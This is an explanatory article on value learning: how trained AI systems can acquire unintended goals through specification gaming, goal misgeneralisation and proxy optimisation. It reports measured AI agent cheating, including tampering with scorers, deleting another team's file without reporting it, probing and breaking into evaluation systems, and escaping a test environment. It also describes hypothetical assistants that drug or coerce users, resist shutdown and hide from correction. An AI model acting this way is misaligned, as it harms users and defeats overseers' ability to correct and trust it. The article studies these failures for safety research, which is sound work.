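# Intended values and natural desires in value learning: why a learner may acquire the wrong goal

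## What is the difference between intended values and natural desires?

Value learning is the part of AI safety research concerned with getting an AI system to act on the values of the people who build or use it. This is difficult because engineers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They choose a measure of success and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until the system scores well. The trained system may behave as though it has a goal, but that goal may not be the one the engineers intended. Good training scores can't rule this out, because several different goals can earn the same scores.

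*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which people select a system from the goal, if any, that the system pursues. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but it pursues no goal. A trained neural network may also pursue no goal, or it may search through possible actions for those that score well by an internal standard that engineers do not set directly.

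Value learning involves three distinct things. The *intended value function* is the ranking of outcomes that the designers want a system to act on, including in situations they did not foresee. The *specified objective* is what they write down or measure, such as a reward function, a set of labels or human ratings. The *learned goal* is the goal that best explains what the trained system does, both in training and outside it.

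### The sweeping robot

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about a cleaning robot. The designers want a clean floor, so in training they score the robot on how clean the floor is. The robot scores well, but the goal it has acquired is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. Nobody could tell the difference in the training rooms, because every sweep of a dusty floor leaves it cleaner. The robot then goes to work in a house where it can scatter the dust it has collected. A robot with the designers' goal would have no reason to do this, but this robot scatters the dust so that it can sweep the floor again.

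The same paper describes two other versions. In one, the robot's goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner, and it works well until it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. In the other, its goal is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans only because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes vanishes for good. This last robot stops cleaning once it understands the world better, even if nothing in the house changes.

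| Term | In the sweeping robot | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Intended value function | A clean floor, in any house | Intended goal, designer's intention |
| Specified objective | The cleanliness score in the training rooms | Base objective, reward function, loss function |
| Learned goal | Sweeping dusty floors as often as possible | Mesa-objective (the standard at work inside the system), behavioural objective (the one its conduct suggests) |

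The word "intended" can confuse readers of this literature. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) use it for the goal that the training score encodes. This works because both papers study cases where the score is right. In other cases, the intended goal can differ from the one the score specifies, and much of the trouble comes from that difference.

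### Reward, policy and two kinds of "value function"

Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. The reward is a number the system receives as it acts, for instance +1 each time the robot leaves a patch of floor clean. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. It can be as simple as a lookup table or involve a long search.

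Reward measures only how good the present moment is. The robot earns nothing for rolling down a corridor, even if the corridor leads to a filthy kitchen. Most RL systems therefore also keep a *learned value estimate*, a forecast of the total reward still to come from a given situation. If *s* is the situation and r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards that follow, V(*s*) is the expected sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, often with later rewards counting for less. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call rewards primary and values secondary, since values are only predictions of reward. Reward comes from outside the system, but the system chooses its actions using its own internal predictions, which can be wrong.

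Textbooks call this forecast the "value function", but writers on value learning use the phrase for something else. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses it for everything a person cares about, represented as a set of pairs. Each pair contains an outcome and a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it, so the function covers even outcomes the person has never thought of. This function describes a person's values, which a machine may or may not come to share, whereas the RL value function is a machine's estimate of its own future rewards. In the term "intended value function", the phrase has the human sense.

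The two senses do have a common root. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's own value function, in the RL sense. De Font-Reaulx starts from a similar picture of human motivation and draws a warning from it. Take Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An observer who tries to work out her rewards from her actions may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she values it because she expects it to lower her chance of catching flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

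V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, xᵢ)

where r(*o*) is the worth of the outcome in itself, and each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. For Miriam, r(vaccinated) is zero and the whole value lies in the effect on flu. If she were immune anyway, the value would drop to almost nothing.

The sweeping robot's error fits this formula well. The designers value sweeping only for its effect on the floor, but the robot's goal treats sweeping as valuable in itself. Nothing in the training rooms revealed the difference.

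### What "natural" means

A robot can end up with one goal even though another fits its training equally well. As Shah and colleagues describe it, training picks a setting of a system's internal numbers by its score on the training data. Two settings can both score well there but behave differently on new data. Which of them training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers the system starts from, and partly on *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

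A *natural desire* is a goal that a particular learner acquires readily because it is simple, salient or well rewarded for that learner. The phrase is not a standard technical term. Papers in the field more often use the term *proxy*, meaning a quantity that correlates with the intended value in some situations but not in others. Langosco and colleagues expect that the proxies a system picks up will tend to be easier for it to learn than the intended objective.

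Whether a desire is "natural" in this sense depends on the learner. A robot with a sensitive brush and a poor camera might most easily learn to seek the feel of passing dust, while one with a good camera might more easily learn to seek the look of a bare floor. Neither goal has to seem natural to a person, and a goal that seems obvious to a person may be hard for a machine to identify.

A goal can be both natural and intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to reach doors, as the designers intended, or to reach red things, since both goals fit the training mazes equally well. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it could head for the doors or the red objects, depending on which goal it learned. If "door" happens to be the easier concept for this learner, the intended goal is also the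 natural one.

### From intention to specification, and from specification to goal

A system can come to pursue something other than what its designers want in two ways. The first is that the specified objective may not match the designers' intention. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it on the other is fairly difficult, and the arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. Specification gaming, which many writers also call reward hacking, means scoring well on the specified objective in a way the designers did not want. The learning algorithm worked properly in this case, but the reward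 was faulty, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls "goal misspecification".

The second place lies between the specified objective and the learned goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a learner competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, after training in which that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues saw this in a game-playing agent that was rewarded for getting a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it to the end. The sweeping robot, as described above, is also a case of goal misgeneralisation, because its designers scored the right thing.

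If the designers had instead rewarded the robot for each sweep of a dusty floor, a robot that scattered dust would have been doing exactly what they specified. Its behaviour would look the same to an onlooker, but the remedy would differ. The designers should then correct the reward, whereas in the original case the reward is fine and they need to change the training rooms or the learner.

The word "competent" matters in the definition because, on Shah and colleagues' account, the system must still have the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, while its behaviour fits some other goal. A robot that gets stuck against a wall in an unfamiliar house has also failed to generalise, but we would not say that it has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason for distinguishing these failures. If a system that plans using a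 model of the world fails through incompetence, a better model should help, but if its model of reward is skewed, a better model of the world lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Why the boundary can blur

Whether a failure is one of specification or generalisation depends on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, which would make levels where the coin never moves a faulty specification. Langosco and colleagues look at the reward, find it correct, and attribute the failure to generalisation. The two groups do not disagree about what the agent does.

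Researchers also differ on how to classify reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward. Krakovna and colleagues list it among the problems to overcome in solving specification gaming, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that it can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The 2025 paper adds that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly from it.

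Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has an account that explains much of this untidiness. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an RL system that plans ahead as having two parts. One part has desires and acts on them. The other is a crude updating rule that compares the reward with how strongly the first part desired what just happened. If a scenario carried ten points of desire and the reward is minus five, the rule edits the desires to shrink the gap. The rule does not take into account why the reward came, so it might, for example, adjust the desirability of whatever the system was thinking about at the time. On this account, desires are learned forecasts of reward, attached to concepts in the system's model of the world.

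A system of this kind cannot query the reward function about a plan it has never tried. It has only its record of past rewards, and many sets of desires fit any such record. In *The Technical Alignment Problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If the designers can only penalise the lies they detect, the two penalties are the same in training. If the system then learns only to avoid getting caught, it seems fair to say either that the designers specified the wrong penalty or that the system drew the wrong lesson from a reasonable one. The same is true of a chatbot that learns to give the answers its raters approve instead of honest ones.

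*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar position using a hypothetical share-trading system. Training rewards the system for making money and penalises it when it is caught insider trading. The paper lists faulty training inputs as one possible cause of misconduct, since successful fraud earned reward, and flawed cognition as another, since part of the model may have learned to track the risk of detection. It warns that the two categories "may not be clearly separable".

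Byrnes also argues that closing the second gap completely could make matters worse. If the system forecast reward perfectly, it would correctly give an extremely high forecast to a plan to seize control of the reward signal, and would carry the plan out. A system whose forecasts miss this has, by definition, a mismatch between its specified objective and its learned goal, but its designers should be glad of it. Byrnes proposes judging each update by whether it brings the system's estimate of good and bad plans closer to the designers' intention. He still considers the two-part division an excellent starting point. It helps classify any failure by whether perfect pursuit of what the designers measured would have led to the same result, as it would have for the Lego arm but not for the robot scored on clean floors.

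### What it means to say that an AI has a desire

To say that a system has a goal is, at the least, to predict its behaviour. Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. This requires no inner representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. In one of their examples, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues, each about an arithmetic expression with two unknown quantities whose values the model had to request. When next asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It behaved as though its goal were to ask the user at least one question before answering. We can describe it this way without supposing that it was curious, and the description helps us predict what the model will probably do with the next expression that has no unknowns.

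If applied too loosely, this standard attributes desires to everything. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick has a behavioural objective, which is to do whatever bricks do. Langosco and colleagues guard against this by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour, one that treats it as an agent pursuing some reward function and one that treats it as a device following a fixed rule. They speak of a goal only where the agent explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable. A robot that carries dust back across a room to sweep it again would be a strong candidate for having a goal.

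Byrnes uses "desires" in a stronger sense, to mean working parts of the system's cognition, and sets aside the view that a system merely acts as if it had them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* likewise refers to "internally-represented goals", which may be explicit reward models or looser representations that play the same role. This stronger claim needs stronger evidence, because behaviour alone cannot show how a system produces it. Where the claim holds, it also supports bolder predictions. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, expect a system that computes its actions from an inner objective to keep following that objective in new situations, whatever its training rewarded. Neither the weak reading nor the strong one implies that the system feels anything.

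## Why can designers not write the intended value into the reward?

A reward function is computer code, so it can only use quantities that a computer can measure. A computer can't measure health or a good education, so designers who want these things have to reward something that tends to go with them. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of RL, propose a way to do this in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a book chapter about future agents that learn mostly by acting in the world. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to "improve my fitness", and the system calculates a reward from the user's heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), describes how a capable assistant could earn that reward without making anyone healthier.

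### The health assistant

If the designers reward the assistant for each step that the user's wearable tracker registers, the assistant could get more reward by taking the tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. If the reward rises with hours of sleep, the assistant could drug the user. If it rises with signs of exercise, the assistant could force the user into "eternal cardio training on pain of death". The assistant would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it would then get no more reward.

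The paint shaker and the forced training are different kinds of failure. With the paint shaker, the tracker records steps that nobody took, and a better tracker would help. In the forced training, the tracker accurately counts steps the user took, but the reward omits nearly everything else the user cares about, such as rest, company and freedom, and improving the tracker would not add them.

Byrnes's scenarios require an assistant that can overpower or deceive its user. He expects future RL agents to be like this, but thinks today's chatbots are mostly different because they learn their habits from human text. A weaker assistant would game the same reward in less extreme ways, such as nagging a user with an injured knee to walk another two thousand steps.

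Developers currently deal with such failures by trial and error. They train a system, watch what it does, and change the reward or the training environment if they dislike the result. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its developers could instead reward it for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes calls trial and error a great approach for today, but argues that it will fail once a system plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide whatever would prompt it.

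### What happens when designers add terms

An obvious fix is to add the missing things to the reward. Silver and Sutton propose letting users report how satisfied they are, and using the reports to adjust how the system combines its signals. On a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He suggested that a system that took account of human distress would detect the harm and start to optimise a different combination of signals.

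Byrnes answers that each new signal gives the system another reading to manipulate. An assistant rewarded for positive feedback can gain by forcing the user to give that feedback. An assistant that loses reward when people show distress can gain by altering the people so that they show less. Byrnes also considers a design in which a small learning system, guided by "good" and "bad" buttons, sets the weights on a hundred measurements. If every possible weighting is dangerous to maximise, a sophisticated method of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". He supports the premise that every weighting is dangerous with examples and by challenging other researchers to write down a reward function that he can't game, but this doesn't prove it.

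An experiment with current models gives a loose parallel. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of text (a "flag"). Each model tried each exercise under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. In the other two sets, Kouremetis told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, and in the harsher one also listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

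The rules cut the rate of cheating by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the harshest version, eight models still achieved some passes by cheating, and for four models the rules increased cheating in some cases. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. The rules were instructions to finished models, whereas a reward term acts during training, so we can't infer from this result how a longer reward function would perform. It does show that a list of prohibitions can work quite well and still shift some of the misconduct to other methods.

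### What a proxy leaves out

These cases illustrate *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*: we measure test scores when we care about education, and citation counts when we care about good research. The law does not specify when targeting a measure starts to cause harm, or how much harm it causes.

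*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) answers these questions for proxies that count some of the things people value and omit the rest. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. The true utility function U depends on all L attributes, but a constraint representing limited resources prevents people from having as much as they like of everything. The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

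Suppose, for example, that the health assistant has 12 units of a user's time and effort to divide among exercise, sleep, cooking and friends. The true value is the sum of the logarithms of the four amounts, so an extra unit of anything matters less the more of it the user already has. The proxy is the same sum with the friends term left out. The user starts out very sociable but neglects the other three.

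| Friends | Exercise, sleep and cooking (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.08 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.30 | 4.39 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.76 | 4.16 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 4.08 | 2.88 |
| 0.03 | 3.99 | 4.15 | 0.64 |
| 0.003 | 3.999 | 4.16 | −1.65 |

At first the assistant helps the user a lot, and the proxy and the true value rise together. The true value peaks at the even split of 3 units each. The proxy keeps rising after that, because it is highest at 4 units each for exercise, sleep and cooking and none for friends. Each tenfold cut in time with friends now lowers the true value by about 2.3 points, while the last cut in the table raises the proxy by less than 0.01. As the time with friends approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

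Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the pattern is general. If the robot's changes settle to a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This holds for any optimisation method that gets to the end and any choice of omitted attributes.

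Whether this is a disaster depends on further conditions. Under a second theorem, the true value will fall below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the table tend to produce this condition. The theorem also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, that the proxy never changes, and that the robot pursues it as far as possible.

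The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but reward only the first two. In the simulation, overall value rises, levels off and then drops. It eventually drops whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

### Does the theorem prove too much?

Neth finds two faults in the compactness condition. One is that the theorem predicts a loss only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. He considers a world with two good things, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, whose true value is *x* + *y*. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and neither *x* nor *y* can go below zero. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 units of each, its value has fallen from 6 to 4.25.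 If it began with 2 of each, maximising the proxy has raised its value from 4 to 4.25.

The other fault is that compactness rules out any utility function with a floor, meaning a limit to how bad things can get. The logarithms in the health example have no floor, since they make a total lack of friends infinitely bad. If we used square roots instead, the even split would be worth 6.93 and the allocation that scores highest on the proxy would be worth 6, which is a modest loss.

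Neth's conclusion is still unfavourable to proxies. He replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. Actual Balance allows utility to have a floor and requires only a ranking of outcomes, whereas compactness depends on numerical utilities. It seems easy to accept for the health assistant, since most people now have some freedom and some company and would not give up all of either for any level of fitness.

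This makes the argument more secure but its conclusion weaker. Neth's version implies a loss of unknown size relative to today, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's implies an unlimited loss. Both concern the long run, and neither predicts what a designer would most like to know, which is how soon the decline will begin.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

One might hope to avoid the problem by choosing the proxy carefully. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), define what a safe choice would have to be. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

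J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from one policy to the other improves the score on one reward function and worsens it on the other. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the other two, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen causes no such reversal, so it is safe despite being incomplete, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or leaves it.

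A small change in what the owner wants can make a safe proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) higher than the kitchen alone.

The safe cases disappear when the robot may act at random. For example, with the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has a lower proxy score, 0.9, but a higher true score, 1.9.

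This is an instance of the main theorem in Skalse and colleagues. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or both rank all policies identically. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same score, so a learner can't learn anything from it. The theorem holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two nontrivial reward functions have weights that rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one total and lower the other, and adjusting the policy's probabilities can always produce that shift. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't remove the problem.

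The result is more favorable for a finite list of policies. As long as some policies on the list behave differently from each other, every reward function can be safely paired with at least one other that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It does not assume scarce resources or diminishing returns, so in this respect it is more general than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. But a single reversal makes a pair hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to find it. The definition also counts harmless reversals. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward.

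They accept that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided it in practice. They also describe earlier experiments in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Because of the theorem, designers can't expect a formal guarantee from an imperfect reward, and they need experiments to find out how often hacking happens.

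### How often do current models game their tasks?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent was told to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This resembles the health assistant's problem, since the agent sacrificed something its instruction left out.

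Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models on this test, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives rates of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

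In a 2025 comment on his own essay, Byrnes had called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model a minor problem in the training setup and predicted that the big companies would soon correct it without any new ideas. The lowest rates in Gray Swan's test fit this prediction well, but the highest suggest that newer models are not automatically free of the problem. A test of this kind can also count only the cheating that its designers know how to recognise, so a low score has limited meaning.

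The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it examined. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models had to find hidden flags, as in Kouremetis's exercises, while an automated monitor looked for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the rates of attempted cheating over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI believes that no attempt succeeded undetected in its published results. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. They are not comparable with Gray Swan's, which come from different tasks and mostly newer models.

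An agent may try to break into computer systems during an evaluation, as two incidents show. When a configuration error made one of AISI's exercises impossible to solve, the model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

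AISI saw no clear trend between capability and cheating, even though stronger models can find more loopholes, and infers that the details of training matter a great deal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this by comparing two closely related models on identical tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had RL post-training, exploited loopholes substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. A comparison of two models can't establish how general the effect is.

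All these tests are run on finished models, so they measure a model's habit of satisfying the letter of a task and do not directly measure flaws in the reward function. We would expect this habit if training had often rewarded such behaviour. The rate can be below 1% in one model and above 60% in another, which suggests that developers' choices affect it.

### When an imperfect proxy still serves

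Each theorem depends on assumptions that designers can try to break, which would make a flawed proxy less risky to use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a true gain. In the health example, the assistant could rearrange exercise, sleep and cooking, but could not take time from friends. It is difficult to make a system avoid side effects on the many things that nobody has listed for it.

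Designers can also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the gain in true value from giving it a little more of the budget. In the first row of the table above, a very small increase in exercise adds nine times as much true value as an equal increase in time with friends, so a proxy that ignores friends works well at first. By the fourth row, time with friends has become the most valuable use of the budget, and the designers should have changed the proxy by then. If they always reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, each short period of optimisation improves the true value until the sensitivities are equal.

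This guarantee holds only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without the assumption about waste, the designers can guarantee no more than zero gain, which they achieve by switching the robot off immediately. They must also be free to revise the proxy, which the kind of system Byrnes fears would try to prevent.

Neth objects that designers who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need a proxy. He would rather they optimise the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving. It doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement, since a bad proxy can do harm from the start.

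Limits on the system's options can help too. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to restrict either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy under controlled conditions and checking that policy before release. Byrnes considers limiting the time horizon, for example by rewarding the assistant for the user's fitness over the next hour. The assistant then has much less reason to seize control, but it also can't plan a year of training. Byrnes doubts that systems with such short horizons would be as capable as the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind.

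Sometimes a flawed proxy is the better choice. Neth compares the value lost by maximising the proxy with the value given up to find out what people truly value and maximise that instead. In his example of happiness and beauty, the best achievable world has a value of about 6.64 and the proxy achieves 4.25, so the proxy is better whenever the alternative would mean giving up more than 2.39. The loss is probably tiny for a step counter that only prints a weekly chart. The loss grows with the power of the system and the number of people it affects, and Neth expects both to make proxy failure more serious for AI than for a single human decision-maker.

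Stopping in time depends on somebody noticing that the true value has begun to fall. The harm may be delayed, or it may have another cause, such as an illness that the health assistant did not cause. The user's reactions are the most direct evidence available, but a system that relies on them has to infer what the user wants from them.

<!-- For the editor: the ICML 2026 "vulnerability games" study is left out until you decide whether the restriction on the full paper also covers its abstract page. -->

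## Why is it hard to work out what people prefer?

If designers can't write down what people value, they might have a machine work it out by watching people. The standard formal version of this idea is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which starts with people's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

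The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses the example of a self-driving car. Engineers could list everything that matters in driving and weight each item, but they would have to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. With IRL, they record human drivers and an algorithm estimates the weights. The engineers want the reward rather than just a copy of the drivers' actions, because a car with the right reward can plan for roads that none of the drivers used, and may drive better than those drivers.

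### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy the best possible one. They assumed that the person acts perfectly. A reward function passes their test if the person could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. For a policy that always takes action 1, the condition is

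(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action *a*.

Here R lists the reward in each situation, P₁ and Pₐ give the chances of moving between situations under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. Someone who gains nothing from any action has no reason to act differently. To choose among the many rewards that satisfy the condition, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that are small, are zero in most situations, and make the observed action much better than the next best. These are sensible rules of thumb, but nothing in the behaviour shows that they pick out what the person wants.

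If people act perfectly, the ambiguity about which rewards they are pursuing is manageable. Some of it is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. An observer can resolve much of the rest by watching the person in different surroundings. For example, a driver who always takes the motorway may want speed or an easy road, and their choice on a day of heavy traffic can show which. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse ambiguity that arises when people make mistakes. Watching them in more places may not resolve it.

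### Behaviour comes from a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by two hidden parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants, and the *planner* p turns those wants into actions, with all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R) = π. The observer is assumed to know π completely, and so can predict what the person would do in every situation, but must still recover p and R from π.

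Suppose that Tom goes running every morning and smokes every evening. At least four pairs of planner and reward predict exactly this.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Tom does, 0 for anything else | Tom wants to run and wants to smoke |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Tom does, 0 for anything else | Tom wants to do neither and gets it wrong every time |
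| Produces Tom's actions whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Tom wants nothing |
| Plans fairly well but gives in to cravings | High for good health | Tom wants to be healthy and has trouble quitting |

All four pairs make the same predictions, so the difference between them matters only when a machine acts on Tom's behalf. A machine using the first pair would buy his cigarettes, one using the second would hide his cigarettes and his running shoes, and one using the fourth would help him quit. The third planner works with any reward function, so Tom's behaviour alone can't rule any out. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy gets and the best reward available. They conclude that, whatever the machine does, for some reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible.

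Knowing exactly how an agent works may not be enough to tell what it wants. In one post, Armstrong imagines an agent that can press button A or button B, and an outside observer who can press button X. The agent's entire program is to press A until the observer presses X, then press B until the observer presses X again, and so on until it shuts down.

Armstrong gives three candidate rewards. If the agent values pressing A, then pressing X is like coercive brain surgery, which makes it act against its wishes. If it values pressing B, then X frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. If it values A after an even number of presses of X and B after an odd number, then X changes what it enjoys, and the agent is rational throughout. One commenter objected that for a living creature this would be a question for biology, since we could check whether pressing X damages the creature.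 That seems a good way to decide, but it assumes that a creature's real wants are the ones it has when undamaged, and the record of its behaviour doesn't include that assumption.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help us work out what people prefer. They measure an object's complexity, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps.

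Any pair that fits Tom's behaviour already contains his policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. A fitting pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

Short programs can also turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table. To build the first reward, for example, a program only has to look up what Tom would do and return 1 if the action matches. So

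K(any of the first three pairs) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these two points imply that the first three pairs are within a small constant of the simplest explanation's complexity. Also, if (p, R) fits, so does the pair with the reward reversed and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two pairs differ only by a couple of minus signs, so a machine that selects only for simplicity can't tell whether Tom wants to be well or ill.

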